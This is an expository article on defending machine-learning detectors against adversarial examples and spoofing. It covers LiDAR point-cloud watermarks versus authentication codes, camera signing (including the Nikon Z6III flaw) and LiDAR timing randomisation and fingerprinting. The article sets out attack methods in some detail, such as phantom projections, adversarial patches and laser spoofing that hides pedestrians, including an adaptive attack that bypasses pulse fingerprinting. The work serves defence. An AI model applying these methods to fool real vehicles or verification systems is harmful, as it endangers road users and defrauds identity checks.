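# Watermarking, distortion detection and sensor fusion as defences of AI detection against adversarial examples and spoofing

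## What an AI detector decides and how it can be deceived

An AI detector is a machine-learning system that decides whether its input contains a particular kind of object, matches a person's identity, or has traces of machine generation. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, banks use them to confirm a customer's face or voice, and newsrooms use them to sort machine-made pictures from photographs. Attackers can deceive all of them with specially prepared input. Defences include watermarks (hidden signals that the holder of a key can test for), distortion detection (tests for traces of tampering) and sensor fusion (combining the readings of several sensors). How much engineers can prove with any of these depends on the detector's task, where the deception entered, and what the attacker knew.

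Finding objects is the most familiar task. The detector takes in a camera, radar or satellite image and returns boxes, each with a score and a label such as "pedestrian" or "ship". The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a detection. An attacker may want to lower a score so that the detector misses a real ship, or raise one so that it reports a pedestrian on an empty road.

To confirm an identity, a system compares a face or voice with a stored sample from the claimed person. An attacker on such a system wants to pass as somebody else or to escape recognition. A detector of machine-made media instead looks for traces that generators leave in speech, images or text, and uses no stored sample. In practice, the two tasks are often combined. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth in a series of public challenges on counterfeit speech, with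 one track for speaker verification that withstands counterfeits and another for detecting machine-made speech on its own. A bank that accepts orders by telephone needs both checks, since a voice that perfectly matches the customer's may have been produced by a computer.

### Adversarial examples and spoofing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) specify that the alteration happens after training, when the model is in use, and that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. In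 a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong label.

Spoofing means presenting a counterfeit signal, object or mark so that a system accepts it as genuine. A counterfeit is defined in relation to the genuine article it imitates, whereas an adversarial example is defined in relation to a model. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would still work on a perfect detector that received the same data. An adversarial example would not, because it relies on an error in the model, but a good enough counterfeit would, because its data are just what the genuine thing would have produced. Several ordinary cases satisfy both definitions.

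An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that covers one area and makes a detector err. Vassilev and colleagues review work in which black and white stickers on a road sign misled a sign classifier, although the sign was not counterfeit. They also describe printed eyeglass frames that let a wearer either evade a face recognition system or pass as another person. A wearer who passes as another person has used an adversarial example to spoof an identity.

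Projecting an image of a pedestrian is closer to pure spoofing. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Tesla braked for a figure projected onto the road. The researchers call such a depthless image a phantom, and they needed no knowledge of the car's detection model. In their view, developers had never trained these detectors to tell real objects from fake ones. The cars in that test are now old, but later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that road art painted in trick perspective made a range of detectors register vehicles where there were none. *Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the idea to face recognition, using an optical illusion that requires no access to the model, the hardware or the person imitated. These fakes are imperfect, however, and Nassi and colleagues could train a separate model to identify their phantoms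 from the camera image alone.

The definition of spoofing also includes intent, which a camera cannot record. *bAdvertisement* (2022) gives examples of object detectors that mistook people pictured in advertisements for real pedestrians, and of a Tesla that read a Burger King sign as a stop sign. Nobody meant to deceive these systems. If an attacker put up a similar picture on purpose, it would be spoofing, but the pixels would be much the same, so a test that flags one case will probably flag the other.

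In a replay attack, the voice belongs to the right person but comes from a recording. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) lists replay as one of three major forms of voice spoofing, along with synthetic speech and converted speech (one person's speech made to sound like another's). Speech researchers now treat adversarial attacks as a form of spoofing too. Wang and colleagues first included them in the ASVspoof challenge in 2024, and *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) counts them among the sixteen spoofing attacks in the evaluation data.

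Forging a watermark means making an unmarked item test as marked. This is spoofing by definition, because the forger presents a counterfeit mark. If the test is a trained model and the forger alters an image until the model classifies it as marked, the image is also an adversarial example. Removing a watermark means making a marked item test as unmarked, which requires no counterfeit.

Ordinary camouflage fits neither definition neatly. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which US Marines tried to approach a system for detecting people. According to Business Insider, two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a box and one walked behind fir branches, and the system detected none of them. Scharre says this was because its developers had trained it on people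 walking. The wide definition of an adversarial example covers these tricks, since the Marines changed the input on purpose and the model erred. But the change was large and involved no calculation, and Scharre thinks a human would easily have seen through it. It seems best to place such tricks at the edge of the category, apart from adversarial camouflage. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes adversarial camouflage as a computed texture that covers an object's whole surface and works from many angles, whereas a flat patch works only from some. The difference matters to a defender because a photograph of a cardboard box is a normal photograph, so a search for unnatural pixels will find nothing.

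### Where deception enters

An attacker can interfere at four points between the world and the detector's answer. One is the scene itself, as with the patch, the projected figure and the cardboard box. The sensor correctly measures what is in front of it, and the data arrive intact. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports tests of such an attack on small vehicles that steered by a single camera. False lane markings projected onto the ground caused large steering deviations, while processing time and frame rate stayed almost normal because the software was working as designed. The vehicles ran slowly and without defences, so the result is weak evidence of how far a production car would swerve, but it shows that monitoring computing load would miss this kind of attack.

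An attacker can also leave the scene alone and tamper with the signal on its way to the sensor. Examples include false satellite-navigation signals and laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on autonomous vehicles, separates direct physical attacks on sensor hardware from adversarial manipulation of the data. Changing the scene and tampering with the signal are sometimes hard to tell apart, since a projector can light up a road or shine into a lens. The distinction matters when there are other sensors, because anything physically present in the scene is there for all of them, though they may register it differently, whereas a false signal may reach only one.

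An attacker can also replace correct sensor data on its way to the detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, and *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) lists the injection of messages into a vehicle's internal network among the threats that engineers have studied longest. Nguyen and colleagues also tested overwriting the steering command after the model has produced it, which no improvement to the detector can prevent.

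The last place an attacker can intervene is the creation of the media file. A synthetic voice message may never have passed through a microphone, in which case there is no original scene to compare it with and no sensor to check. The detector has only the file to examine, and legitimate processing also changes files. ASVspoof 5 applies the kinds of compression used in telephony and storage to both genuine and spoofed speech, so a detector cannot treat every sign of processing as a sign of fraud.

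### What the attacker knows

Researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the system. In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can often send it inputs and see the output, which may be a full score or only the final label. Even this access is enough for many attacks, which typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in recent work on classifiers. The attacker may also build a substitute model and find adversarial examples that fool it, which often work on the real target too. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the trained parameters.

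An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as part of the white-box setting, but the two are worth separating because an attacker may know a great deal about a model without knowing that a second program checks its inputs. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is a weak test, and many published defences have later failed against adaptive attackers.

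Actual fraud has often needed only much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used for benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. They also cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. Both cases predate the current generation of image generators, and convincing deepfakes are unlikely to have become harder to make since. A sound evaluation therefore has to cover both informed and crude attackers, because a defence tuned to the faint patterns of computed attacks may fail against a simple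 disguise.

### What a defender can ask

A watermark is a signal that someone embeds in data or in an emission using a secret key, and that anyone with the key can test for. A defender can use it to check whether data come from the claimed source. A fragile watermark should break when anyone alters the data, which reveals the tampering. For example, a camera can mark each frame so that a damaged mark triggers an alarm. A robust watermark should survive cropping, compression and other editing, so that a reader can still establish a picture's origin after it has been shared. In dynamic watermarking, a related technique from control engineering, the operator adds secret random variation to a control command and checks that the sensor readings respond to it.

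A camera's watermark can't show whether the objects in front of the camera are real. If an attacker projects an image of a pedestrian into the scene, the camera will still put a valid mark on the frame, because the frame did come from the camera.

Distortion detection tests whether an input departs from the statistics of untouched data, or whether the detector's output changes under mild processing such as smoothing. It needs no key and no cooperation from the source, which makes it attractive for inputs of unknown origin. Its weakness is that it assumes deception leaves a statistical trace. For the perspective paintings in *PHANTOM*, images with and without the attack had a correlation of about 0.97 and nearly identical feature values.

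Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision. A defender can use it to expose deception through a consistency check, which tests whether readings from two sensors, or from two moments, are compatible with the same scene. For example, a projected image of a pedestrian returns no radar echo, but this helps only if the vehicle has radar and its software takes the missing echo into account. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the Tesla in their experiment braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had detected nothing. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla has since moved to driver-assistance systems that deliberately omit radar and LiDAR.

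### Errors and base rates

All these tests can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs flagged, and the miss rate is the share of attacked inputs not flagged. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other, so neither rate means much alone. Speech researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. *ASVspoof 2019* kept it only as a secondary measure, alongside a cost function that reflects how both the spoofing and the countermeasure affect the reliability of speaker verification.

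The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker intended. This rate depends on whether the output counted is the detector's or the whole system's. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the driving system's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages of planning and control.

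A low false-alarm rate can still be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose that an attacker has tampered with one camera frame in 100,000, and that a test catches 99% of attacked frames and flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 frames the test will on average raise 0.99 true alarms. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,999 frames, which makes about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. In general, if p is the share of inputs under attack, d the share of attacks that the test catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

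share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

and here that share is about 0.1%. At 30 frames per second the 100,000 frames pass in just under an hour, with a false alarm roughly every three seconds. No driver would put up with it, and a car that braked at each alarm would be more dangerous than the attack.

Catching the last 1% of attacks would change almost nothing in this calculation. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before even half of the alarms were real. Nassi and colleagues reported in 2020 that their phantom detector caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, but the strength of that result depends on the sample size. If a detector raises no alarms on n independent clean inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take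 about 300,000 such inputs without a single alarm.

The example is simplified. Attacked frames tend to come in runs, so an operator can wait until the alarm has persisted for several frames. This helps as long as the false alarms in neighbouring frames have separate causes, but low sun or a dirty lens will affect all of those frames together. Base rates also vary widely between uses. If one input in 100 is an attack, the same test gives one false alarm for each real one, and a clerk who reviews suspicious benefit claims could handle that many false alarms.

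## Watermarks and signatures that protect sensor data in transit

A car's LiDAR sends its measurements, a three-dimensional cloud of points, over the car's internal network to the computer that looks for vehicles and pedestrians. These networks generally have no built-in way to verify which device sent a message. An attacker who has broken into one can pose as the LiDAR and send a cloud with a car added or a cyclist deleted, so even a perfect detector will give a wrong answer. Engineers try to prevent this with an integrity check, which tests whether the data received match what the sensor sent.

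*Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection* (Marazzi, Longari and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a fragile watermark to check LiDAR data for tampering. The watermark hides a secret message in the positions of the points.

### A message in the point cloud

The LiDAR and the driving computer share a secret key and keep their clocks synchronised. Each feeds the key and the current time into a cryptographic hash function, which returns a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. Ideally the bits change at least once per scan, so that an attacker who replays a recorded scan sends outdated bits.

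The LiDAR divides the space around the car into slabs of thickness T, separately along each of the three axes. Each slab holds one bit. To read the bit, the computer averages the distances of the slab's points from one of its faces. An average of T/2 or more counts as 1, and a smaller one as 0. If a slab already holds the bit that the message requires, the LiDAR leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it moves every point in the half where the average lies by T/2 into the other half.

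Suppose a slab 2 units high contains three points, at heights 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8. Their average is 0.8, which is below the midpoint of 1, so the slab encodes a 0. If the bit should be 1, the LiDAR raises the two lower points by 1, to 1.2 and 1.4, which brings the average to about 1.47. This always works, because all the points are then in the upper half, so their average is too. No point leaves the slab, since a point in the lower half can rise by half the slab's height without passing the top. The points' other two coordinates don't change, so the LiDAR can write bits along one axis without changing those on the others.

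The driving computer divides the space in the same way, reads the bits and compares them with its own copy of the message. Any slab with the wrong bit is suspect. Every point belongs to three slabs, one for each axis. If all three have the wrong bit, the change lies where they cross, in a cube with sides of length T. If only one does, the computer can only narrow the change down to that slab, which may be 10 cm thick but as wide as the whole scan.

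The LiDAR skips empty slabs and saves the bit for the next slab that contains points. If an attacker deletes every point in a slab or adds points to an empty one, the rest of the message shifts by one place and about half of the remaining bits will be wrong. This makes the tampering obvious but hard to locate.

### Tests on recorded drives

Marazzi and colleagues tested the watermark on KITTI, a public collection of driving data with about 120,000 points in each LiDAR scan. They mostly used slabs 10 cm thick, which means moving points by 5 cm. To simulate inserted objects, they took 14 marked scans and copied each visible object to a thousand other positions, and the check detected 98.6% of the copies. To simulate removed objects, they deleted 68 objects from 25 scans, one at a time, and the check detected 64 of the deletions, or 94%. Both rates fell slightly when they doubled the thickness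 of the slabs more than 20 metres away.

The tests included only 68 deletions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Some misses are expected because the method relies on averages, and deleting a few points from a crowded slab may not push the average across the midpoint. But a real attacker would have to hide an object for many scans in a row, each with a new message, so the check would have several chances to catch the attack. The researchers tested single scans, so their results don't show how much this would help.

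There were no false alarms, which is unsurprising with stored files because the receiver of an unaltered scan repeats the sender's arithmetic. On a real network, lost data or a slow clock could also corrupt the message, and the check couldn't distinguish these faults from an attack.

The LiDAR completes ten scans a second, so each step has to take less than 0.1 seconds. On a laptop processor, embedding the message took 0.039 seconds on average and 0.056 at worst, while reading it took 0.032 on average and 0.038 at worst. The computer can read the message while it looks for objects, but embedding delays each scan because the LiDAR has to finish it before sending. A car at 100 km/h travels about 1.1 metres during the average delay.

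The watermark moves real measurements, so it could also make the detector less accurate. Marazzi and colleagues ran a detector called PointPillars on 16 scans with and without the mark. In the worst cases, the box around an object moved by 8.7 cm, changed length by 11.5 cm and turned by 3 degrees. With thicker slabs at a distance, these figures rose to 17 cm, 26 cm and 4 degrees. The researchers consider the 10 cm results acceptable because a LiDAR's limited angular resolution already causes errors of about half a metre at long range. But they don't report how many objects the detector found in one version of a scan and missed in the other, which would matter more than a shift of a few centimetres. PointPillars was already several years old in 2024, and newer detectors may be affected differently.

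### Attackers who know about the watermark

Marazzi and colleagues tried to avoid flaws in earlier LiDAR watermarks. Changalvala and Malik published one in 2019 that uses quantisation, or rounding values to a fixed set of levels. It divides space into small cubes and moves the points in each cube to one of eight positions, which encodes three bits. According to Marazzi and colleagues, its designers did not explain how it handles empty cubes. If the receiver skips the bits for an empty cube, an attacker can delete an object without disturbing the rest of the message. If the bits carry over to the next occupied cube, an attacker can read them there and compensate by filling as many cubes as they empty.

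Long and colleagues instead divided the space into spherical rings around the LiDAR and stored each bit in the points' average distance from the sensor. An attacker could move an obstacle from in front of the car to behind it without changing any of these distances. Marazzi and colleagues argued that both flaws exist but did not carry out the attacks. In *Sensor Data Integrity Verification for Real-time and Resource Constrained Systems*, Changalvala (2021) also analysed the vulnerability of quantisation and proposed moving the centres of the cubes as a countermeasure.

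Marazzi and colleagues' own watermark carries bits over from empty slabs too. They accept that an attacker might read the bit in a slab, but argue that changing the points there would risk disturbing the other slabs that contain them. This seems too optimistic, because the LiDAR itself can write bits along one axis without disturbing the other two, and an attacker could do the same. The message is the only secret, and anyone who knows how the slabs are laid out can read it from a genuine scan. An attacker who intercepts a scan could therefore, in principle, transfer its message to a false one before the message expired. The insertions and deletions in the tests were not designed to preserve the watermark, so the detection rates of 94% and 98.6% are weak evidence of how well it would detect an adaptive attacker.

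### Watermark or authentication code

The conventional way to protect a message is a message authentication code (MAC). The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. If the code is well designed, an attacker without the key can do no better than guess the tag for an altered message. With a 64-bit tag, each guess has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Copying the tag from a genuine scan onto an altered one won't work, because the tag depends on every bit of the scan. If the sender includes the time in the calculation, the receiver can also recognise replays.

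A message authentication code (MAC) provides a much stronger guarantee than the watermark. It would expose a one-millimetre change in one point as reliably as the deletion of a lorry, without altering the measurements. Supporters of watermarks therefore have to show that a MAC is impractical in a car. They argue that a watermark lets the receiver check data while using them, shows where the data have changed, and uses no extra bandwidth.

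The argument about checking in parallel works against encryption, since a computer can't use encrypted data until it has decrypted them, but it is weaker against a MAC, which doesn't hide the data. Changalvala objects that an application still has to wait for the receiver to remove the MAC, but acknowledges that verification can run in parallel with any of these methods. Removing a few bytes from the end of a message should take almost no time, though.

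A single MAC for a whole scan shows only that something in it has changed, but the sender can divide the scan into blocks and compute a tag for each one. If every point consists of four 4-byte numbers, a scan of 120,000 points is about 1.9 megabytes. Splitting it into blocks of 100 points, each with an 8-byte tag, would add 0.5% to its size and let the receiver identify every altered block.

The bandwidth argument depends on the network. Many car sensors use a standard called CAN, in which each message carries at most 8 bytes, so an 8-byte tag would fill a whole message. The newer CAN FD allows 64 bytes, but the tag would still take up an eighth of the space. This is a problem for radars that send short lists of objects over CAN, and Changalvala adds that each radar would need extra hardware to store keys and verify signatures. But LiDARs generally use Ethernet, which is so much faster that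 a few extra bytes per scan make no difference. The LiDAR watermark also needs a secret key and synchronised clocks, so it doesn't avoid the work of managing them.

For LiDAR, then, a MAC looks like the better choice. But a watermark stays in the data even when someone stores or copies them without the MAC tag, and Changalvala suggests using this to trace data after they have left the car.

### Photographs signed in the camera

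A MAC works well when one company controls both ends of the connection. It cannot prove to newspaper readers that a photograph is genuine, because anyone who can check the tag also has the key needed to forge one. A digital signature solves this problem with two keys. The camera signs the photograph with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to the camera.

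The C2PA standard, from a group of technology and media companies called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies digital signatures to photographs and other media. The camera attaches a signed record to each picture. In Nikon's version, this record can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Compatible editing software can add later changes to the record.

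Because the record is attached to the file rather than hidden in the pixels, anyone can remove it, and social media platforms often do when users upload pictures. A missing record is therefore poor evidence of forgery. A valid record may also contain mistakes. Canon (2026) launched a C2PA system for news organisations that adds timestamps from trusted outside authorities, but warns that the time of capture comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong. The outside timestamp can prove that a record existed by a certain time, but not how much earlier someone took the picture.

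A more serious problem came to light in 2025, days after Nikon released an update on 27 August that made the Z6III its first camera to support its signing service. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found that he could make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode can combine a stored file with a new shot. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether the stored file was authentic before signing the result. Horshack first obtained a valid signature for a picture taken with a camera that had no certificate, and later for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. He did not need to break the cryptography, because the camera signed the pictures with its genuine key.

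Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces the email, in which Nikon says the credentials on users' existing pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Because the same certificates covered genuine and false pictures, honest photographers lost their proof too.

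Even so, the withdrawal did not immediately stop the false pictures from passing as genuine. The available checking tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so they continued to accept Horshack's images, though they rejected them when he forced the check. Owners who had not reconnected their cameras to Nikon's online service could also keep signing new pictures. Nikon could not change the checking tools itself, and Horshack asked the developers of one of them to check for revocation by default.

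Nikon seems to have been slow to restore the service. In May 2026, DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* still described the company as working on C2PA functions. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* does not list signing among the changes in a later update, version 2.01.

### From authentic data to a true detection

It is tempting to reason that if the data are authentic, whatever the detector finds in them must be true. Suppose that a detector reports a pedestrian in a frame with a valid signature. To conclude that there really is a pedestrian, we need five premises:

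1. Only the genuine device could have produced a valid signature for this frame.
2. The device signs only what its own sensor has measured.
3. The sensor has measured the scene in front of it, without interference.
4. The things in the scene are what they appear to be.
5. The detector has correctly identified what the sensor measured.

The same argument applies to a watermark or a MAC. The cryptography supports only the first premise, and the rest need separate evidence. Nikon's signatures were valid, but the camera had signed pictures that its sensor had not taken. Similarly, if an attacker fires laser pulses at a LiDAR to create false echoes, the LiDAR will watermark the false points along with the real ones. To catch this, an engineer can put a secret into the LiDAR's own pulses, compare the scan with camera or radar data, or search the scan for points that no real object could have produced.

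An adversarial patch leaves the first four premises intact. When stickers on a real road sign make a detector misread it, the camera still records the sign and stickers accurately, adds a signature to the frame and sends it unchanged. No integrity check could reveal this attack, however strong its cryptography, because the check compares the data that arrived with the data that were sent, and these are identical. A fragile watermark might even help the attacker a little, since it rules out lossy compression in transit, which could have weakened the adversarial pattern.

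If someone points a camera that signs its images at a monitor showing a generated picture of a pedestrian, the signature correctly confirms that the camera took the photograph, and the detector is right that the image looks like a pedestrian. It would still be wrong to conclude that a person was standing in front of the camera.

Some manufacturers have tried to close this gap. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records extra information when a photo is taken to confirm that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. News organisations had access first, and Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that individual photographers could subscribe from 2 December 2026. The evidence that the system works is Sony's own claim, and Sony gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

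Even a perfect depth test would catch only flat copies. A mannequin in the road or a staged event would pass because it has depth, and stickers on a road sign would pass because the sign is a real object at a real distance. The test could also reject genuine photos of posters and paintings, which may be as flat as a screen. Sony accepts that its service confirms how a photo was made and not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

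Signatures are more useful for checking whether a machine generated a picture, because they are meant to establish a file's origin. Some AI companies put marks in their generated images, which identify machine-made pictures rather than camera captures. If a camera really did capture the file, no image generator produced it directly, and a newsroom may not need a detector. But the camera could have photographed a generated picture on a screen, and a signature alone won't show the newsroom that a machine made everything in the photograph.

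## Secret signals that a system sends out and checks on return

A signature on sensor data can't expose a laser beam that enters a LiDAR from outside. But a system can vary its own signals or actions, such as the light a LiDAR emits or the steering of a car, in ways that nobody else can predict. A genuine response will have the same variation, which a counterfeit prepared in advance will lack.

This works only if the attacker does not learn the variation in time to copy it, and if the test is strict enough to reject responses that match by luck.

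### Laser echoes and false echoes

Most LiDARs fire a short laser pulse in a known direction and time the echo. If the echo arrives after a time Δt, the surface that reflected it is cΔt/2 away, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the round trip. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the measured point by 15 cm.

A laser spoofer fires its own pulses at the LiDAR. When several valid pulses arrive after one shot, the LiDAR generally keeps the strongest, so a bright false pulse replaces the real echo. The attacker can move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. To insert a car, the attacker has to time thousands of pulses so the points form its outline. Erasing a car is easier, because its points can end up anywhere else, including so close to the LiDAR that it discards them as unreliable.

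To insert a chosen shape, an attacker must know when the LiDAR will fire each pulse. Older LiDARs fire on a fixed schedule, which an attacker can learn. Many newer ones vary the interval between shots at random, which is called timing randomisation. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which they fire pulses in pairs with a random gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and any protection against attackers is a by-product.

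Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how much protection these signals give in a study of nine LiDARs released between 2016 and 2021. On the oldest, the Velodyne VLP-16, they inserted more than 6,000 points in a shape of their choice, with a typical error of about 10 cm within a scan. Only about 2,000 points are needed to represent a nearby car. Earlier attackers had managed around 200, and had to exploit weaknesses in the detector to make so few points register as a car. An attacker who can insert a complete outline doesn't need the detector to make a mistake, so the attack is pure spoofing.

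None of the other LiDARs allowed this. One older model fires two lasers at once, so the false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. On models with timing randomisation, the false points scattered along the beams, with a typical error of 1.5 to 110 metres depending on the model.

The researchers tested how detectors respond to such scattered points by adding them to recorded scans. Without randomisation, a false car fooled five detectors trained on the KITTI driving data in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. But the training data mattered as much as the LiDAR. Across five versions of one detector design, each trained on a different collection of driving data, the attack's average success under randomisation ranged from 10% to 100%. The most easily fooled versions had learned to recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps them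 detect a car mostly hidden by a lorry but also lets an attacker fake one with very few points.

Timing randomisation was much less effective against removal. An attacker who only wants to scatter an object's points doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires, because almost any wrong arrival time will scatter them. In one outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. The researchers also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began 18 metres or more away, the car crashed in every run with all three LiDARs that lacked fingerprinting, including one that randomised its timing.

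There were no crashes in 70 simulated runs with the fingerprinting LiDAR, a Hesai XT32. Only about 100 false points got through in each scan, too few to erase a car. But 100 points were often enough to insert a fake one, and in the simulations fingerprinting of this strength reduced the success of insertion by only 3% on average.

### The rule that failed

A 2024 workshop paper by Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues, *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*, undercut the XT32's good result by identifying a weakness in its rule for accepting an echo. The LiDAR checks only the gap between two pulses, with some tolerance for measurement error, and accepts the echo even if other pulses arrive too. An attacker who sends enough pulses can therefore produce a matching gap without knowing the secret one.

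The new attack requires only a rough estimate of where the LiDAR is scanning. With the LiDAR and the spoofer both stationary, it removed at least 96% of the points from two fingerprinting models, within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Over 95% of the objects more than six metres away in the KITTI data would fit in a window of that size. The previous attack had removed at most 20% of the points from these two models. A third model was so tolerant that the previous attack already defeated it.

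In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested both attacks on a private road. A car with a LiDAR on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a spoofer at the roadside tried to hide the pedestrian. Against a LiDAR with timing randomisation but no fingerprinting, the older attack worked in at least 96% of frames at 60 km/h until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in 76% to 100% of frames over the same range, so the attack clearly reduced detection.

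The adaptive attack on a fingerprinting LiDAR is harder to judge, because the detector often missed the pedestrian anyway:

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% |

The attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres but made no measurable difference between 20 and 30 metres. At the closest range, the detector did better under attack than without it, which suggests that the figures for that range reflect a poor detector and few trials. A car that first notices a pedestrian at 30 metres and takes half a second to react has just under 22 metres left to stop, so the attack might not have caused a collision. The researchers did make a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable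 car, but at 5 km/h and with an older LiDAR that had neither defence.

The obvious fix is a longer code with more pulses in each measurement. Eye safety limits this, because the LiDAR has to divide a fixed amount of laser power among the pulses. Sato and colleagues estimate that range falls with the square root of the number of pulses, so going from two to eight would halve it. They suggest cleverer codes, or lasers at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, which the eye tolerates better.

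A stricter rule could also reject any measurement with extra pulses. The true echo would still be lost, but the car's sensor would report a fault instead of an empty road. But rain and wire fences also return several echoes from one shot, so the rule would have to allow for them.

No fingerprint can exclude a relay, in which the attacker captures the LiDAR's own pulses and sends them back, because these pulses are genuine and contain the right code. But as Hayakawa and colleagues point out, relayed pulses can only create points farther away than the spoofer. If the spoofer is 30 metres away, a relayed pulse can't arrive earlier than an echo from 30 metres. The unpredictable code prevents the attacker from sending a matching pulse early, so the attacker can't place a false obstacle between the spoofer and the car.

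### Listening during a silence

A sensor can also check for an attacker by pausing its own signal. In 2015, Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA, a challenge-response scheme for sensors that emit a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor switches off its emissions at random moments. Anything it then receives, apart from background noise, can't be an echo of its own signal.

An attacker could try to stop transmitting at the same moments as the sensor, but the attacker's equipment needs time to detect that the sensor has stopped. PyCRA checks for the false signal that continues during this delay. This assumes that physics and electronics set a minimum reaction time that even a skilled attacker can't avoid.

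Shin and colleagues objected in 2016 that the defence also depends on how fast the defender samples. A digital sensor takes readings at intervals and misses what happens between them. If it takes a reading every ten microseconds and the attacker stops transmitting one microsecond after the sensor does, the first reading in the silence may already look clean. The defender therefore has to sample faster than the attacker can react. A manufacturer has to pay for fast electronics in every sensor it sells, while an attacker can buy them for a single attack.

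Random silences should still work well against a spoofer that fires continuously without watching the LiDAR, such as the one used in the older removal attack. The LiDAR loses one real measurement with each skipped shot, but any strong pulse that arrives during the silence is suspicious. The silences only reveal the attack, though, and can't recover a pedestrian's echoes that the spoofer has drowned out.

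### Signals from satellites

A satellite-navigation receiver can't send a challenge because it only receives signals. It calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so the satellites have to supply the unpredictable part of the signal.

Europe's Galileo system authenticates its navigation messages with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellites broadcast their orbits and clock corrections with a message authentication code, then release the key for that code about half a minute later. Any receiver can then use the key to check the message. A receiver with a roughly accurate clock can also reject messages that arrive after their key was released, which prevents attackers from using the published key to forge them. The service became operational in July 2025 after several years of public testing.

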